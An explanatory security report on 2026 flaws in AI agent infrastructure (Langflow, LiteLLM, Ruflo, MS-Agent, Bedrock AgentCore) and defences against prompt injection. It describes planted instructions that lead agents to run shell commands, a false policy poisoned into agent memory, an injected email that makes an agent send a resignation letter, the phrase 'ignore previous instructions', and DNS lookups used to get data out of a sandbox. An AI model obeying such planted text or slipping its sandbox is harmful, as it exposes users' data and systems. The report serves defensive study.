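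On 25 March, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use. It gave federal agencies until 8 April to apply the vendor's mitigations or, if there were none, stop using the product. Langflow (2026) announced version 1.9 on 13 April, five days after the deadline. The new version also let administrators turn off custom Python components, which is a useful extra safeguard for those who don't need them.

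Version 1.9.0 may not have fully fixed the flaw. OSV's *CVE-2026-48519* (2026) describes a flaw in the same endpoint that also lets a stranger supply Python code. It lists 1.9.0 and 1.9.1 as affected and 1.9.2 as fixed. Neither that entry nor the advisory behind it explains whether the researcher bypassed the earlier fix or independently found the original flaw, in which case the list of affected versions is too broad. Operators who couldn't tell had good reason to keep the blocking rule until they installed 1.9.2.

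Nine days after the advisory for that flaw, IBM (2026), which handles Langflow's security reports, disclosed a third one, CVE-2026-10560. It let strangers who had a valid job number read data from other people's flows as they ran, or cancel the jobs. The flaw was in endpoints under the same path, affected versions up to 1.9.6, and was gone in 1.10.0. IBM listed no workarounds, but two of the three rules should have helped:

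| Rule | Code sent in `data` (CVE-2026-33017 and CVE-2026-48519) | Reading or cancelling jobs (CVE-2026-10560) |
|---|---|---|
| Block everything under the path | Stops it | Stops it |
| Block or delete the `data` field | Stops it | Misses it |
| Require a login at the proxy | Stops strangers only | Stops strangers only |

The narrow rule disrupts the service least, but it covers only the flaw its author knew about, so the proxy login is worth keeping permanently wherever anonymous visitors don't need access. Sysdig also advises against exposing Langflow directly to the internet without a proxy login.

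Before removing a rule, an operator can repeat Engelberg and Ouzan's check by installing the new version on an isolated copy of the server and running the known attack against it. The copy must have no filter in front of it, because the filter would have blocked the attack against 1.8.2 too.

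## LiteLLM and Ruflo: how interim protection fails

An operator can install a temporary measure correctly and still be compromised. In April 2026 the developers of LiteLLM, a widely used AI gateway, disclosed a flaw that seemed to require a valid key to exploit. Six weeks later, researchers showed that a second flaw made the key unnecessary. The developer of Ruflo, a platform for running groups of AI agents, fixed a critical flaw within a day of hearing about it, but the update did not remove anything an attacker had already written into the agents' memory.

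### LiteLLM's key requirement

Each application or employee that uses LiteLLM gets a "virtual key" instead of the model providers' own keys. A virtual key works only on the company's gateway and can have its own limits. A contractor's key, for example, might allow only one cheap model.

LiteLLM can also connect models to outside tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Some of these tools run on the gateway's own machine, so their settings include the command that starts them. Two endpoints, `/mcp-rest/test/connection` and `/mcp-rest/test/tools/list`, let users test the settings before saving them. According to the project's advisory, quoted in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)*, the endpoints ran whatever command the request contained and checked only that the sender had a valid key. Saving a tool already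 required an administrator's account, but testing one did not, so the contractor could run any command on the gateway.

This flaw, CVE-2026-42271, affects versions 1.74.2 to 1.83.6. Version 1.83.7 limits both endpoints to administrators. *CVE-2026-42271 Chained with CVE-2026-48710*, from the security company Horizon3.ai, dates the disclosure to 20 April and the fix to 8 May. But Safety's *PyPI* (2026), a copy of the advisory dated 25 April, already names 1.83.7 as the fixed version. 8 May is when NVD's *CVE-2026-42271* (2026) appeared, so anyone who relied on that database learned of the flaw about two weeks late.

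Operators who could not upgrade at once had some reason to think they could wait. If a dozen employees held keys, an attacker had to be one of them or steal one of their keys.

### How BadHost removed it

LiteLLM is built on Starlette, an open-source framework that handles web requests for Python programs. Other projects that depend on Starlette include vLLM and FastAPI, a popular tool for building web services, according to Techzine. On 26 May researchers disclosed a flaw in Starlette, CVE-2026-48710, which they named BadHost.

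A web request contains a path, which identifies the page or function the visitor wants, and a Host header, which names the site. Starlette combined the two to rebuild the full address without checking that the Host header was valid, so a malformed header could change the path in the rebuilt address. According to Tenable's *CVE-2026-48710*, attackers could bypass any security check that relied on this address instead of the original path.

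According to LiteLLM's *Fixed in 1.84.0+*, the login check took the path from the rebuilt address, while the server used the original path to decide which function to run. The check could therefore treat a request for a protected function as a request for a public page, which needs no key. Langflow and a filter in front of it can interpret the same request differently in much the same way, but in LiteLLM both interpretations happened inside one server.

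On 1 June Horizon3.ai confirmed that a stranger could combine the two flaws to run commands on a LiteLLM server. The combination scored 10.0. UMBRASEC scores BadHost alone at 6.5, so a company that acts quickly only on high and critical scores would have left BadHost for later.

CISA added CVE-2026-42271 to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 8 June and gave federal agencies until 22 June to deal with it. Help Net Security reported that there were then no public details of the attacks and no confirmation that attackers were also using BadHost.

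Installing LiteLLM 1.83.7 did not fix the login check. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-388* (2026) scores the bypass, which GitLab lists separately as CVE-2026-49468, at 9.5 and lists every version before 1.84.0 as affected. An operator who upgraded to 1.83.7 in April without updating Starlette was protected against the combination Horizon3.ai tested, but someone without a login might still have reached other management functions. Horizon3.ai therefore told operators to update Starlette to 1.0.1 as well, which stops malformed Host headers from affecting the rebuilt address. LiteLLM 1.84.0 fixes the problem in LiteLLM itself by taking the path from the original request.

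### Which measures still worked

Horizon3.ai advised operators who could not upgrade to block the two test endpoints, let only trusted parts of the network connect, and rotate the keys stored on the gateway, meaning replace them and cancel the old ones. It also told them to search their logs for unusual Host headers and unexpected commands. Once an attacker could combine the flaws, these and other measures gave very different protection:

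| Measure | Does it stop a stranger using both flaws? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Requiring a LiteLLM key | No | The login check and the server using the same path |
| Rotating keys | No, but it makes stolen keys useless | The intruder no longer having access |
| Checking the Host header at a proxy | Often | The proxy rejecting or replacing bad headers |
| Blocking the two test endpoints | It stops the commands only | All traffic passing through the proxy |
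| Requiring a separate login in front of LiteLLM | Yes | The login system not having a similar flaw |
| Keeping LiteLLM on a private network | Yes, from outside | No attacker already being on that network |

BadHost works through the Host header and doesn't change the original path, so a proxy rule that blocks the two paths, written like the simplest Langflow rule, should still stop the attack. The rule doesn't protect LiteLLM's other management functions. LiteLLM's maintainers ask operators of exposed servers to check their records for unexpected changes to keys, users and settings.

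Sources differ on how much protection a proxy that checks the Host header gives. According to the OSV advisory, most deployments are unaffected because any layer that validates or normalises the header blocks the bypass. LiteLLM's own page calls such filtering "only a stopgap", since a common proxy setting passes the visitor's header on unchanged. LiteLLM's caution is justified, because two companies can run the same proxy software in front of the same version of LiteLLM and only one may be protected, depending on its proxy settings.

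A private network held up better, but it too protected less than before. Before BadHost, an attacker who had taken over an office computer still needed a LiteLLM key. Afterwards, the attacker only needed to be able to connect, so the network was the company's only remaining barrier.

Operators should record what each temporary measure depends on. Requiring a key protected LiteLLM only if nobody untrusted had one, LiteLLM checked every request, and the check used the right path. Few operators could have guessed in April that the third condition would fail. But a list of the packages installed with LiteLLM would have included Starlette, and an operator who followed Starlette's advisories would have had reason to reconsider the key requirement on 26 May, 13 days before CISA's listing.

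A permanent fix can also depend on something that fails. On 13 October the security company Check Point described two more LiteLLM flaws, CVE-2026-35029 and CVE-2026-59823. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the flaws could let anyone with an account gain administrative access in versions before 1.83.9. The fix in 1.83.7 reserved the test endpoints for administrators, so on 1.83.7 and 1.83.8 an ordinary user might have been able to become an administrator and then run commands as before. Check Point recommends testing restricted accounts to see whether the restrictions work.

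### What intruders left behind on a LiteLLM server

On 26 August, Microsoft (2026) described a break-in at a LiteLLM gateway. It had high confidence that the attackers had probably entered through the exposed gateway, which it called consistent with the combination of CVE-2026-42271 and BadHost. This does not confirm that the attackers used both flaws.

The attackers first read the gateway's environment variables, which can hold the provider keys, LiteLLM's master key and the password for its database. They used the database password to copy the records of models and virtual keys. They also prepared the machine to mine cryptocurrency and removed other intruders' mining jobs. To keep their access, they added their own login key to an account on the machine and marked some of their files so that ordinary deletion would fail.

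Upgrading LiteLLM would not have undone any of this. The attackers could still have used their login key to get back in, and the stolen provider keys would have worked from any computer. An operator who blocked the test endpoints in June therefore also had to find out what had happened before then.

Beyond Microsoft's case, the cloud security company Wiz recorded sustained attacks on LiteLLM while running decoy servers for 90 days, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026).

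Microsoft suggests measures that would limit the damage from a break-in whichever flaw the attacker used. A gateway needs to contact only its model providers and a few other services, so its operator can block all other outgoing connections. The attackers' program had three ways of sending out stolen keys, but a firewall outside the machine could have stopped all three. Microsoft also advises keeping provider keys in a managed secret store instead of environment variables, and giving each team a virtual key with a spending limit. The limit caps the bill if someone steals a virtual key, but it doesn't apply to stolen provider keys.

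### Ruflo's fix did not clean its memory

Ruflo coordinates groups of agents that work through Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. The agents reach their tools through the MCP bridge, a program that offered 233 of them, including one that runs commands. SecurityWeek's *Critical Ruflo Flaw Lets Attackers Spawn Rogue AI Swarms* reports that the standard deployment file made the bridge and the conversation database accept connections on every network interface. The bridge required no login. As with LMCache's example file, a firewall could still block outside connections.

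Noma Security reported the flaw, CVE-2026-59726, on 30 June. The Hacker News' *Ruflo MCP Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Commands and Poison AI Memory* (2026) credits the project's maintainer, Reuven Cohen, with fixing it within 24 hours, in version 3.16.3. The flaw scored 10.0. MITRE's *CVE-2026-59726* (2026) includes a 9 July CISA assessment that recorded no exploitation. Noma published its detailed findings on 29 July.

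The response was fast, coming within 24 hours of Noma's report, but operators had been exposed since they first started Ruflo with the port open. Anyone who did so in early March had been running an open server for nearly four months when the fix came out, and remained exposed until they installed it.

During that time, an attacker could have altered AgentDB, the store where Ruflo's agents save patterns that guide their later work. *RufRoot* (Callahan, 2026) describes how Noma's researchers tested this on their own Ruflo server by planting a false company policy about SOC 2, a standard for security audits. The policy instructed the agents to include a web address controlled by the attacker in every deployment script they wrote.

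Installing Ruflo 3.16.3 blocks outsiders from the bridge but leaves the poisoned entry in AgentDB, where agents keep using it. In *RufRoot Exposed the Hidden AI Agent Attack Surface*, Mote quotes the project's guidance: "A patched redeploy alone does NOT undo poisoning."

### What to check, replace and rebuild

Operators first need to know whether an outsider could have connected. If firewall records go back to the day they installed Ruflo and show no unknown machine reaching the bridge or the database, they can reasonably keep their keys and their agents' memory. Records inside the container are weaker evidence, because an intruder who could run commands could also erase the command history. If the records are missing or incomplete, it is safer to assume someone got in.

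The Hacker News and Noma Security's *Noma Labs Discovers Critical Vulnerability* (2026) together give this list for exposed Ruflo servers:

| What an attacker could reach | What the operator should do |
|---|---|
| Ports 3001 (bridge) and 27017 (database) | Close them immediately |
| Containers | Rebuild them from a clean image |
| Model providers' keys | Treat them as stolen and replace them |
| Stored conversations | Check the database for changes |
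| AgentDB | Look for planted patterns and remove them |

It is better to cancel the old keys with the provider at once and enter new ones only on the rebuilt server, even though the service is down in between. In another break-in in Microsoft's report, attackers had altered RAGFlow, a program that lets language models search a company's documents, so that it sent them each provider key when somebody entered it. An operator who replaced the keys on that server before cleaning it would have given the attackers the new ones.

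Operators have to replace more than the provider keys. On the LiteLLM gateway, the intruders also looked for the master key, the database password and the passwords for the administration pages. LiteLLM asks operators of exposed servers to replace any keys created during the exposure window, since an intruder could have issued one. Such a key would look like an ordinary employee's and would keep working after the upgrade.

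### Whether anyone can prove that a memory store is clean

An operator can check a program file against the vendor's original, but an agent's memory is supposed to change as the agent works, so it has no original to check against.

Searching for suspicious entries is unreliable too. Mote, who writes for the security company Synack, points out that the system may have summarised a planted instruction, copied it or merged it into another pattern. A search for the attacker's original words would then miss it. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), the Cisco researcher Idan Habler says agents can also pass a planted entry to other users' sessions or to the helper agents they start. Deleting it from one store may leave copies elsewhere.

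Watching for strange behaviour is a poor way to tell whether an agent's memory has been poisoned. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* covers a study by the security company Forcepoint in which an agent picks up a false fact from hidden text on a web page and relies on it weeks later in an unrelated task. A planted rule about deployment scripts likewise has no visible effect until someone asks for a deployment script.

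Software can help with part of the search. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* (2026) describes an open-source tool that checks what agents read from and write to their memory. In its developers' test, the tool caught 37 of 40 attacks, including every planted instruction, and raised no false alarms on 15 harmless samples. It missed two access keys that were slightly longer than it was built to recognize and one large entry just under its size limit.

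These results are encouraging, but they are weak evidence of how the tool would perform on a store like Ruflo's. The developers have yet to test it against attackers who adapt to its published rules. Noma's false policy would also be harder to spot than a crude instruction, because it resembles the policies companies give their agents. And 15 harmless samples are too few to measure the false alarm rate, because a tool that wrongly flagged 18% of harmless entries would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 15. At that rate, someone would have to check about 1,800 entries by hand in a store of 10,000.

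The tool can also record digital fingerprints of entries that should never change, and save snapshots of the whole memory that the operator can restore. Both help only if they were made before the attack. If a Ruflo server was exposed from its first day, every snapshot might contain planted entries.

GajShield's *Ruflo MCP Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Commands and Poison AI Memory* recommends comparing the memory with trusted backups and resetting it if its integrity remains in doubt. Mote would also prefer a clean rebuild then, though he doesn't think companies can rebuild a whole AI system every time they are unsure. If agents have been filling the store for only a month, a reset probably takes less work than a careful review. If they have been filling it for two years and the port was open for only the last week, the operator can restore a backup from before that week and add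 back the newer entries whose source is known.

That requires a record of each entry's source. Habler wants companies to keep such records and to give entries expiry dates. An operator could then delete everything that arrived through the exposed bridge, without having to judge each entry by its wording. But the records would have to be on another machine, because an intruder who can run commands on the Ruflo server could alter them along with the memory.

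## MS-Agent: containing an AI agent that can be tricked into running commands

MS-Agent is an open-source framework for building AI agents, published by ModelScope, Alibaba's platform for sharing AI models. Its agents can analyse code, research a topic and use outside tools. The framework's Shell tool runs commands on the operating system. On 2 March 2026, the CERT Coordination Center's *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2026) disclosed CVE-2026-2256, a flaw that let an attacker use text an agent was reading to make it run the attacker's commands.

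The attack starts when a user asks the agent, for example, to summarise a document or review someone else's code. The document or code contains instructions meant for the agent. If the model follows them, it writes a command and passes it to the Shell tool. The attacker needs no account on the machine. The command runs with all the MS-Agent process's privileges, so it may be able to copy access keys, change files or install a program that lets the attacker back in later.

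Before running a command, MS-Agent's `check_safe()` function compared it with a denylist of forbidden patterns. As in a web filter, a denylist misses attacks written in a new way, and the same shell command can be written in many ways. CERT/CC reported that attackers could get around the default list. According to SecurityWeek, Itamar Yochpaz, the researcher who found the flaw, got a command past all six of the tool's validation layers.

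The attack works only if the model follows the planted text and the check then lets the command through. ModelScope could fix the check, which has an ordinary programming mistake, but language models in general are prone to following planted instructions, and that weakness would remain after any correction to MS-Agent's code.

### Whether version 1.6.0 fixed it

CERT/CC notified ModelScope on 15 January and, having received no statement or patch, published its notice 46 days later. ModelScope released version 1.6.0 on 23 March, and Snyk's *Arbitrary Command Injection Affecting ms-agent package, versions [0,1.6.0)* (2026) recommends upgrading to it. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2668* (2026), published in July, lists the last affected version as 1.6.0rc1, a test release from February, but lists no fixed version.

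There is little evidence that 1.6.0 contains a fix. The release notes in ModelScope's *MS-Agent* describe new features but no security changes, and ModelScope's project page, with news up to July, doesn't mention any either. The databases may have listed 1.6.0rc1 as the last affected version because it was the newest one when CERT/CC published its notice. If so, a scanner that compares version numbers will report 1.6.0 as safe although nobody has checked it.

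Operators can find out whether 1.6.0 is still vulnerable by reading its command check, or by testing an isolated copy, as JFrog's researchers did with Langflow 1.8.2. Until then, it is safer to treat 1.6.0 as vulnerable, especially since Snyk records a demonstration exploit.

In its *Security Policy*, ModelScope asks people to report injected text that leads to unsafe use of tools, so its silence doesn't mean that it considers the behaviour intended. The same page showed no published advisories.

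The severity score could also mislead operators. OSV lists the flaw at 6.5, a medium score, which assumes that an attack exposes and alters only a limited amount of data and doesn't interrupt the service. That is hard to reconcile with CERT/CC's description of an attacker running any command the process is allowed to run. Rating all three effects as high would raise the score to 9.8.

### How a model mistakes data for instructions

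Attacks like this one, in which a model follows instructions planted in the text it reads, are called prompt injection. The standard explanation for why they work is that the model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of tokens, and predicts which token should come next.

In SQL injection, an older kind of attack, someone types database commands into a form on a website, and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's input to the database separately, so the database never treats the input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, NCSC technical director David C argues that language models have no equivalent separation between commands and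 input.

His example is a recruitment system that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. The recruiter's question and the candidate's sentence are both English text in the same prompt. Developers can make the attack harder by putting markers around the CV and telling the model to treat everything inside them as data. But the model still has to interpret the markers correctly, and a well-written injection can cause it to misinterpret them.

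### Whether anyone can patch this weakness

The difficulty of patching AI models predates today's agents. In *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), a report on a 2022 workshop of security and machine-learning specialists, Musser, Lohn and colleagues noted that correcting a model may require expensive retraining, may make it worse at its normal work, and may not be possible. They expected companies to keep using models with known weaknesses and rely more on mitigations.

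*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) describes many such weaknesses as unpatchable, which it notes is unusual in security but has precedents. Spectre, a family of flaws in modern processors, has no general fix, and neither does the insecure protocol that networks use to exchange routes for internet traffic. In both cases, engineers block known attacks and add other layers of protection. Sinha and colleagues suggest treating the general weakness as a class and its occurrence in each product as a separate vulnerability. Prompt injection would then be the class and CVE-2026-2256 one member of it, which ModelScope can fix even though the class persists.

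The main reply is that developers can retrain models to resist these attacks. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes doing this for an agent that operates a web browser. OpenAI trained a second model to attack the agent. The attacker wrote an injection, tested it against the agent in a simulation, and used the results to revise it several times before submitting a final version. OpenAI then trained the agent to ignore the attacks that had succeeded.

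The attacking model found methods that OpenAI's human testers had missed. In one test, it planted an email telling the agent to send the user's boss a letter of resignation. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the resignation letter. OpenAI gave no success rates before or after the retraining, so it is unclear how much safer the agent became.

Anthropic tested its own browser agent on 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025) reports that attacks succeeded in 23.6% of cases without the new safeguards and in 11.2% with them. Three months later, *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* (2025) reported a success rate of about 1% for a newer model with better safeguards. The tests were different, so the results don't measure a single trend, but both support the claim that training and filters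 make a large difference.

They still don't make it a patch like those in the other cases. After the change to LMCache's message format, nobody could exploit the pickle flaw on an updated server, however often they tried. By contrast, an injection with a 1% chance of success has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. Real attempts are not independent, since an injection that fails in one email will probably fail in a copy of it, but an attacker can easily send many different emails.

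OpenAI says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to the scams that people fall for. Companies protect themselves from scams by training employees to recognise fraud and by preventing any one employee from emptying the bank account. The equivalent of that second safeguard for an agent is to limit what it can do after it has been fooled.

David C's argument depends on how current models work, and he writes only that injection may never be fully mitigated, so somebody may yet design a model that keeps instructions and data apart. An operator of MS-Agent can't wait for that and can't retrain a model that a vendor hosts, but can choose which model the framework calls. A model trained to resist injection is a useful mitigation, but its protection disappears if somebody later switches to a cheaper model without checking that it resists injection too.

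### Controls that work after the model has been fooled

CERT/CC advised operators to use MS-Agent only with content they trusted or had checked, to isolate it, and to replace the denylist with a list of permitted commands. Underhill (2026), in *MS-Agent Flaw Enables Remote Code Execution via AI Agents*, adds the option of disabling the Shell tool. These measures differ mainly in whether they depend on the model's judgement:

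| Control | Does it work when the model has been fooled? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the Shell tool | Yes, for commands sent through that tool | Other tools may also run commands |
| Permitting only listed commands | Yes, for anything not on the list | Listed commands can do harm too |
| Human approval | Only if the person notices | People stop reading the requests |
| Sandbox without secrets | It limits the damage but doesn't stop the command | Files and connections that lead out of it |
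| Input filter | No | Nothing happens after a miss |

**Removing the command-running tool** is the best choice when the agent doesn't need it. An agent that summarises reports, for example, has no reason to run commands. Without the tool, a tricked model can only write a bad summary or misuse its remaining tools.

The operator has to check which other tools can execute code. MS-Agent's *Tools* lists several besides the shell executor. One runs Python programs, and another runs Python notebooks, from which a model can also issue simple shell commands. Removing only the shell executor could therefore leave the agent with much the same abilities.

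**Permitting only listed commands** means replacing the denylist in `check_safe()` with an allowlist. Ordinary code checks each command against the list, so the result doesn't depend on how persuasive the injected text is. The Python package safecmd breaks a command line into its components and checks them against the list. It also checks where the command would write files. If any part fails, safecmd runs none of the command line.

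The check has to break up the line because a shell command can contain other commands. If it looked only at the first word, it might approve a harmless command with a harmful one nested inside it. Salesforce's coding agent therefore requires a person's approval for certain nested forms, even when the command is on the user's safe list.

The list of allowed commands is harder to write than it sounds. Suppose a company uses an agent to review code sent in by outsiders, and allows it only to read files and run the project's tests. Running the tests also runs the outsiders' code, so an attacker could put harmful instructions in a test without having to fool the model. General-purpose programs such as Python cause the same problem, because an agent that can run Python can do almost anything. A short list of narrow commands with fixed options offers real protection, but many agents are useful because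 they can do more than that.

**Human approval** lets a person stop an action the model has chosen before the agent carries it out. Docker's agent software asks for confirmation before it runs shell commands or writes files, unless the user has turned confirmation off with the `--yolo` option. A person who read the resignation letter first would have stopped the agent from sending it.

A shell command is harder to judge than a message because the user has to understand what the command does. An agent working on a large program may also ask for approval dozens of times an hour. Most requests will be harmless, so the user gets into the habit of clicking "yes". Approval therefore works best for a few consequential actions, such as sending a message or publishing code, and worst for routine commands like those involved in MS-Agent's flaw.

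The approval screen also needs to show the command itself. MS-Agent's notebook tool, for example, takes code along with a short description of what it does. The model writes both, so a tricked model could attach a reassuring description to harmful code.

**A sandbox without secrets** lets the command run where it can do little harm. If the sandbox contains no access keys or customer data and has no network access to other machines, an attacker who controls it gets some computing time and the files the agent was working on. Network isolation is often less complete than operators believe, as a flaw in Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore showed.

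MS-Agent reads its key for ModelScope's model service from an environment variable. If an operator puts the whole framework into one container, the agent's commands may be able to read that key. The operator can better protect the key by running the framework outside the sandbox and sending only the commands into it.

MS-Agent's documentation describes a shell executor that works this way unless the operator chooses local execution, which the developers do not generally recommend for production. This executor may not be the Shell tool that Yochpaz tested, so operators should check where their agent's commands run, for example by asking it to print the machine's name.

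MS-Agent also shares a folder on the host machine with the sandbox, so that the agent's work survives when the sandbox closes. An attacker could leave a script there that does no harm until an employee runs it on a computer outside the sandbox. Files from the folder should therefore be treated as untrusted.

Operators can combine a sandbox with a command list. The *Sandbox Shell Tool* in AG2, another agent framework, has separate settings for where commands run and which commands the agent may use. If the company reviewing outsiders' code used both, the sandbox would contain the harmful test that the list allowed, and the list would block many commands that an attacker might use to try to escape the sandbox.

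A refused command is also a useful warning. David C expects attackers to need several attempts to get an injection right, and recommends logging failed tool calls. If an agent summarising a report tries to contact an unknown server, somebody should check the report for injected instructions.

**An input filter** examines text before the model reads it and removes or blocks anything that looks like an injection. Unlike the other measures, it offers no protection once the model has been fooled, so its value depends on how many attacks it catches. David C is particularly wary of filters that search for known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can express the same idea in many other ways. Modern filters are usually trained models, which recognise many rewordings but still make mistakes.

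CERT/CC's advice to use only trusted content is safer than a filter, but it rules out much of what people want agents for. It also has to apply to chat messages, since an attacker who can type to the agent can give it malicious instructions without hiding them in a document. Like LMCache's example deployment, MS-Agent's web interface accepts connections on every network interface by default, so operators should bind it to the local machine or restrict who can connect.

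### What filters achieve, and what they cost

*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis, Song and colleagues at Meta, 2025) tests an input filter called PromptGuard 2, a small model trained to recognise injections. The tests use AgentDojo, a collection of 97 simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks in which some of the data contains planted instructions. The paper also tests the filter together with AlignmentCheck, a larger model that reads the agent's reasoning and looks for signs that the agent has stopped working on the user's request.

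| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| Input filter | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| Input filter and reasoning check | 1.75% | 42.7% |

The filter alone blocked more than half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and the agent completed almost as many tasks, so there is little reason not to use one. Adding the second model stopped nine out of ten of those attacks, but the agent then completed about a tenth fewer tasks than it did without protection. Attackers who adapt to a filter succeed more often than fixed tests suggest. For an agent that can run any command on a company's server, even a 1.75% attack success rate would be too high without another barrier behind the filter.

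### Keeping untrusted text away from privileged actions

Another approach is to give a fooled model no power to misuse. David C cites a rule from an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes someone's text, its permissions should drop to that person's. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do only what the company would let a stranger do.

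Debenedetti, Shumailov, Fan and colleagues (2025) built a more flexible version, called CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It divides the work between two models and an ordinary program:

1. The first model sees only the user's request and writes a plan in the form of a short program. It never reads emails, documents or web pages.
2. The second model reads the untrusted text and extracts what the plan asks for, such as an address or a date. It has no tools.
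3. An interpreter, which is conventional software, carries out the plan. It records where each piece of data came from and checks the operator's rules before every action.

Suppose a user asks the system to send Bob the file he requested in the meeting minutes. An attacker who can edit the minutes might replace Bob's address with another, and the second model would extract the wrong address. But the attacker can't add a new step to the plan, because the first model wrote the plan without seeing the minutes. The interpreter also records that the address came from an untrusted document, so a rule can stop it from sending a confidential file there.

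On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with this guarantee, compared with 84% for the same kind of system without protection. These figures aren't directly comparable with Meta's because the researchers used different models, but they suggest that strong separation need not reduce task completion much more than a strict filter does. Separation also doesn't depend on recognising the attack.

The guarantee covers the system's actions but not the truth of what it writes, so the second model may still repeat a false claim from a document in a summary. Somebody also has to write the rules, and a rule that allows files to be sent to any address would defeat the purpose.

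An operator can get part of the benefit without installing CaMeL. In the recruitment example, a model without tools could read each CV and fill in a form with fixed fields, such as years of experience and a score from one to ten. A separate agent with access to the company's calendar would see only the form. A candidate could still trick the model into giving a ten, but could not send instructions to the agent as long as the form has no free-text field.

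This arrangement suits work whose steps are known in advance, but it suits MS-Agent's more ambitious uses less well. An agent repairing a program has to run it, read the error message and use that message to choose the next command. If the message comes from an outsider's code, the agent has to plan its work from untrusted text. Operators who want that kind of agent have to assume that it will sometimes run a harmful command, and should build the sandbox to contain the damage.

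## Amazon Bedrock AgentCore: network isolation that was incomplete

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service for building and running AI agents. Its Code Interpreter is a sandbox where an agent can run the code it writes. AWS had described the interpreter's "sandbox" network mode as "complete isolation with no external access". On 16 March 2026, BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) reported that code inside the sandbox could still look up domain names through DNS, and that an attacker could use these lookups to get data out.

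Computers use the Domain Name System (DNS) to find the numeric address behind a name such as example.com. If the nearest DNS server doesn't have the address stored, it queries a server chosen by the domain's owner. Sandbox mode blocked connections to outside addresses but allowed these queries, so code that supposedly had no network access could use them to send information to a domain's owner.

The attacker first had to get code into the interpreter. Prompt injection is one way, as with MS-Agent. BeyondTrust also pointed to the interpreter's 270 or more third-party packages, since an attacker who tampered with one could run code whenever an agent used that package.

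### From the report to the repair

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2025 | BeyondTrust reports the lookups to AWS |
| 22 October | AWS reproduces a full demonstration and acknowledges its impact |
| 1 November | AWS deploys a first fix |
| 17 November | AWS says it has withdrawn the fix and is working on a better one |
| 23 December | AWS says it will change the documentation instead |
| 16 March 2026 | BeyondTrust publishes its findings |
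| 15 April | AWS blocks the technique |

AWS gave the problem a CVSS score of 7.5, down from an initial 8.1. According to The Hacker News, it had no CVE number. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, independently reported the same behaviour to AWS on 17 November and published its account in April.

Gebala (2026), in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, tested the service on 26 April in AWS's Frankfurt region. In sandbox mode, code could no longer look up google.com or github.com. It could look up AWS's own services, but could connect only to S3, AWS's file storage. Gebala thinks AWS made the change before 7 April, which conflicts with BeyondTrust's date, but his test came after both dates and can't show which is right.

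AWS also changed its documentation, replacing the promise of complete isolation with "limited external network access". Unit 42 quotes a version saying that the interpreter could perform DNS resolution. AWS's *Resource management* no longer mentions DNS resolution and now describes the access as limited to AWS services, which fits what Gebala found.

### Whether it was a flaw

In a statement that BeyondTrust reproduced, AWS said its services were "operating as expected". Sandbox mode is supposed to let code use S3, and code has to look up S3's address before connecting. For complete isolation, AWS recommended "VPC mode", which connects the interpreter to a virtual private cloud (VPC), a private network that the customer configures and can protect with a DNS firewall.

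This defence has some merit. BeyondTrust itself says that access to S3 was a key customer requirement, and AWS withdrew its first fix because of unspecified "other factors", which may mean that the fix broke something customers relied on. But the need for S3 access explains only why code had to look up AWS's domain names. Since April, sandbox mode has allowed those lookups and refused all others.

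Customers had also chosen the mode based on an inaccurate description. Unit 42 says users who trusted the word "sandbox" often gave these interpreters permissions they would never have given one with internet access. AWS's position became more reasonable once the documentation described the behaviour accurately, but anyone who had read the old page in October 2025 had to reread it to learn of the correction.

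When a vendor calls a behaviour intended, operators may get no CVE number and no fixed version to wait for. By contrast, AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026), which covers a flaw in the AgentCore toolkit for Python that customers install themselves, gave the affected versions, the fixed version and a workaround for customers who could not upgrade. A company that relied on CVE lists would have heard about the toolkit flaw but not about the lookups. Companies are safer treating an "intended" behaviour that breaks their security assumptions as a vulnerability with no release date for a fix.

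### What isolation has to cover

| What to isolate | What the operator has to limit | The interpreter in sandbox mode |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming connections | Who can send it code | Anyone with the AWS permission to call it |
| Outgoing connections | Which addresses the code can contact | S3 only |
| Name lookups | Which names the code can look up | Any name until April 2026, then only AWS services |
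| Cloud permissions | What the code can do in the company's AWS account | Whatever its role allows |
| Shared storage | Which files it shares with other programs | The S3 storage its role covers |
| Host kernel | Access to the core of the host's operating system | A small virtual machine for each session |

The last row describes AgentCore's strongest protection. Containers on one machine normally share its kernel, so a kernel flaw can let code escape its container. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and BeyondTrust praised AWS for using one here. The researchers didn't need to break out of the virtual machine because they could send data out through the lookups.

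### Controlling outgoing traffic

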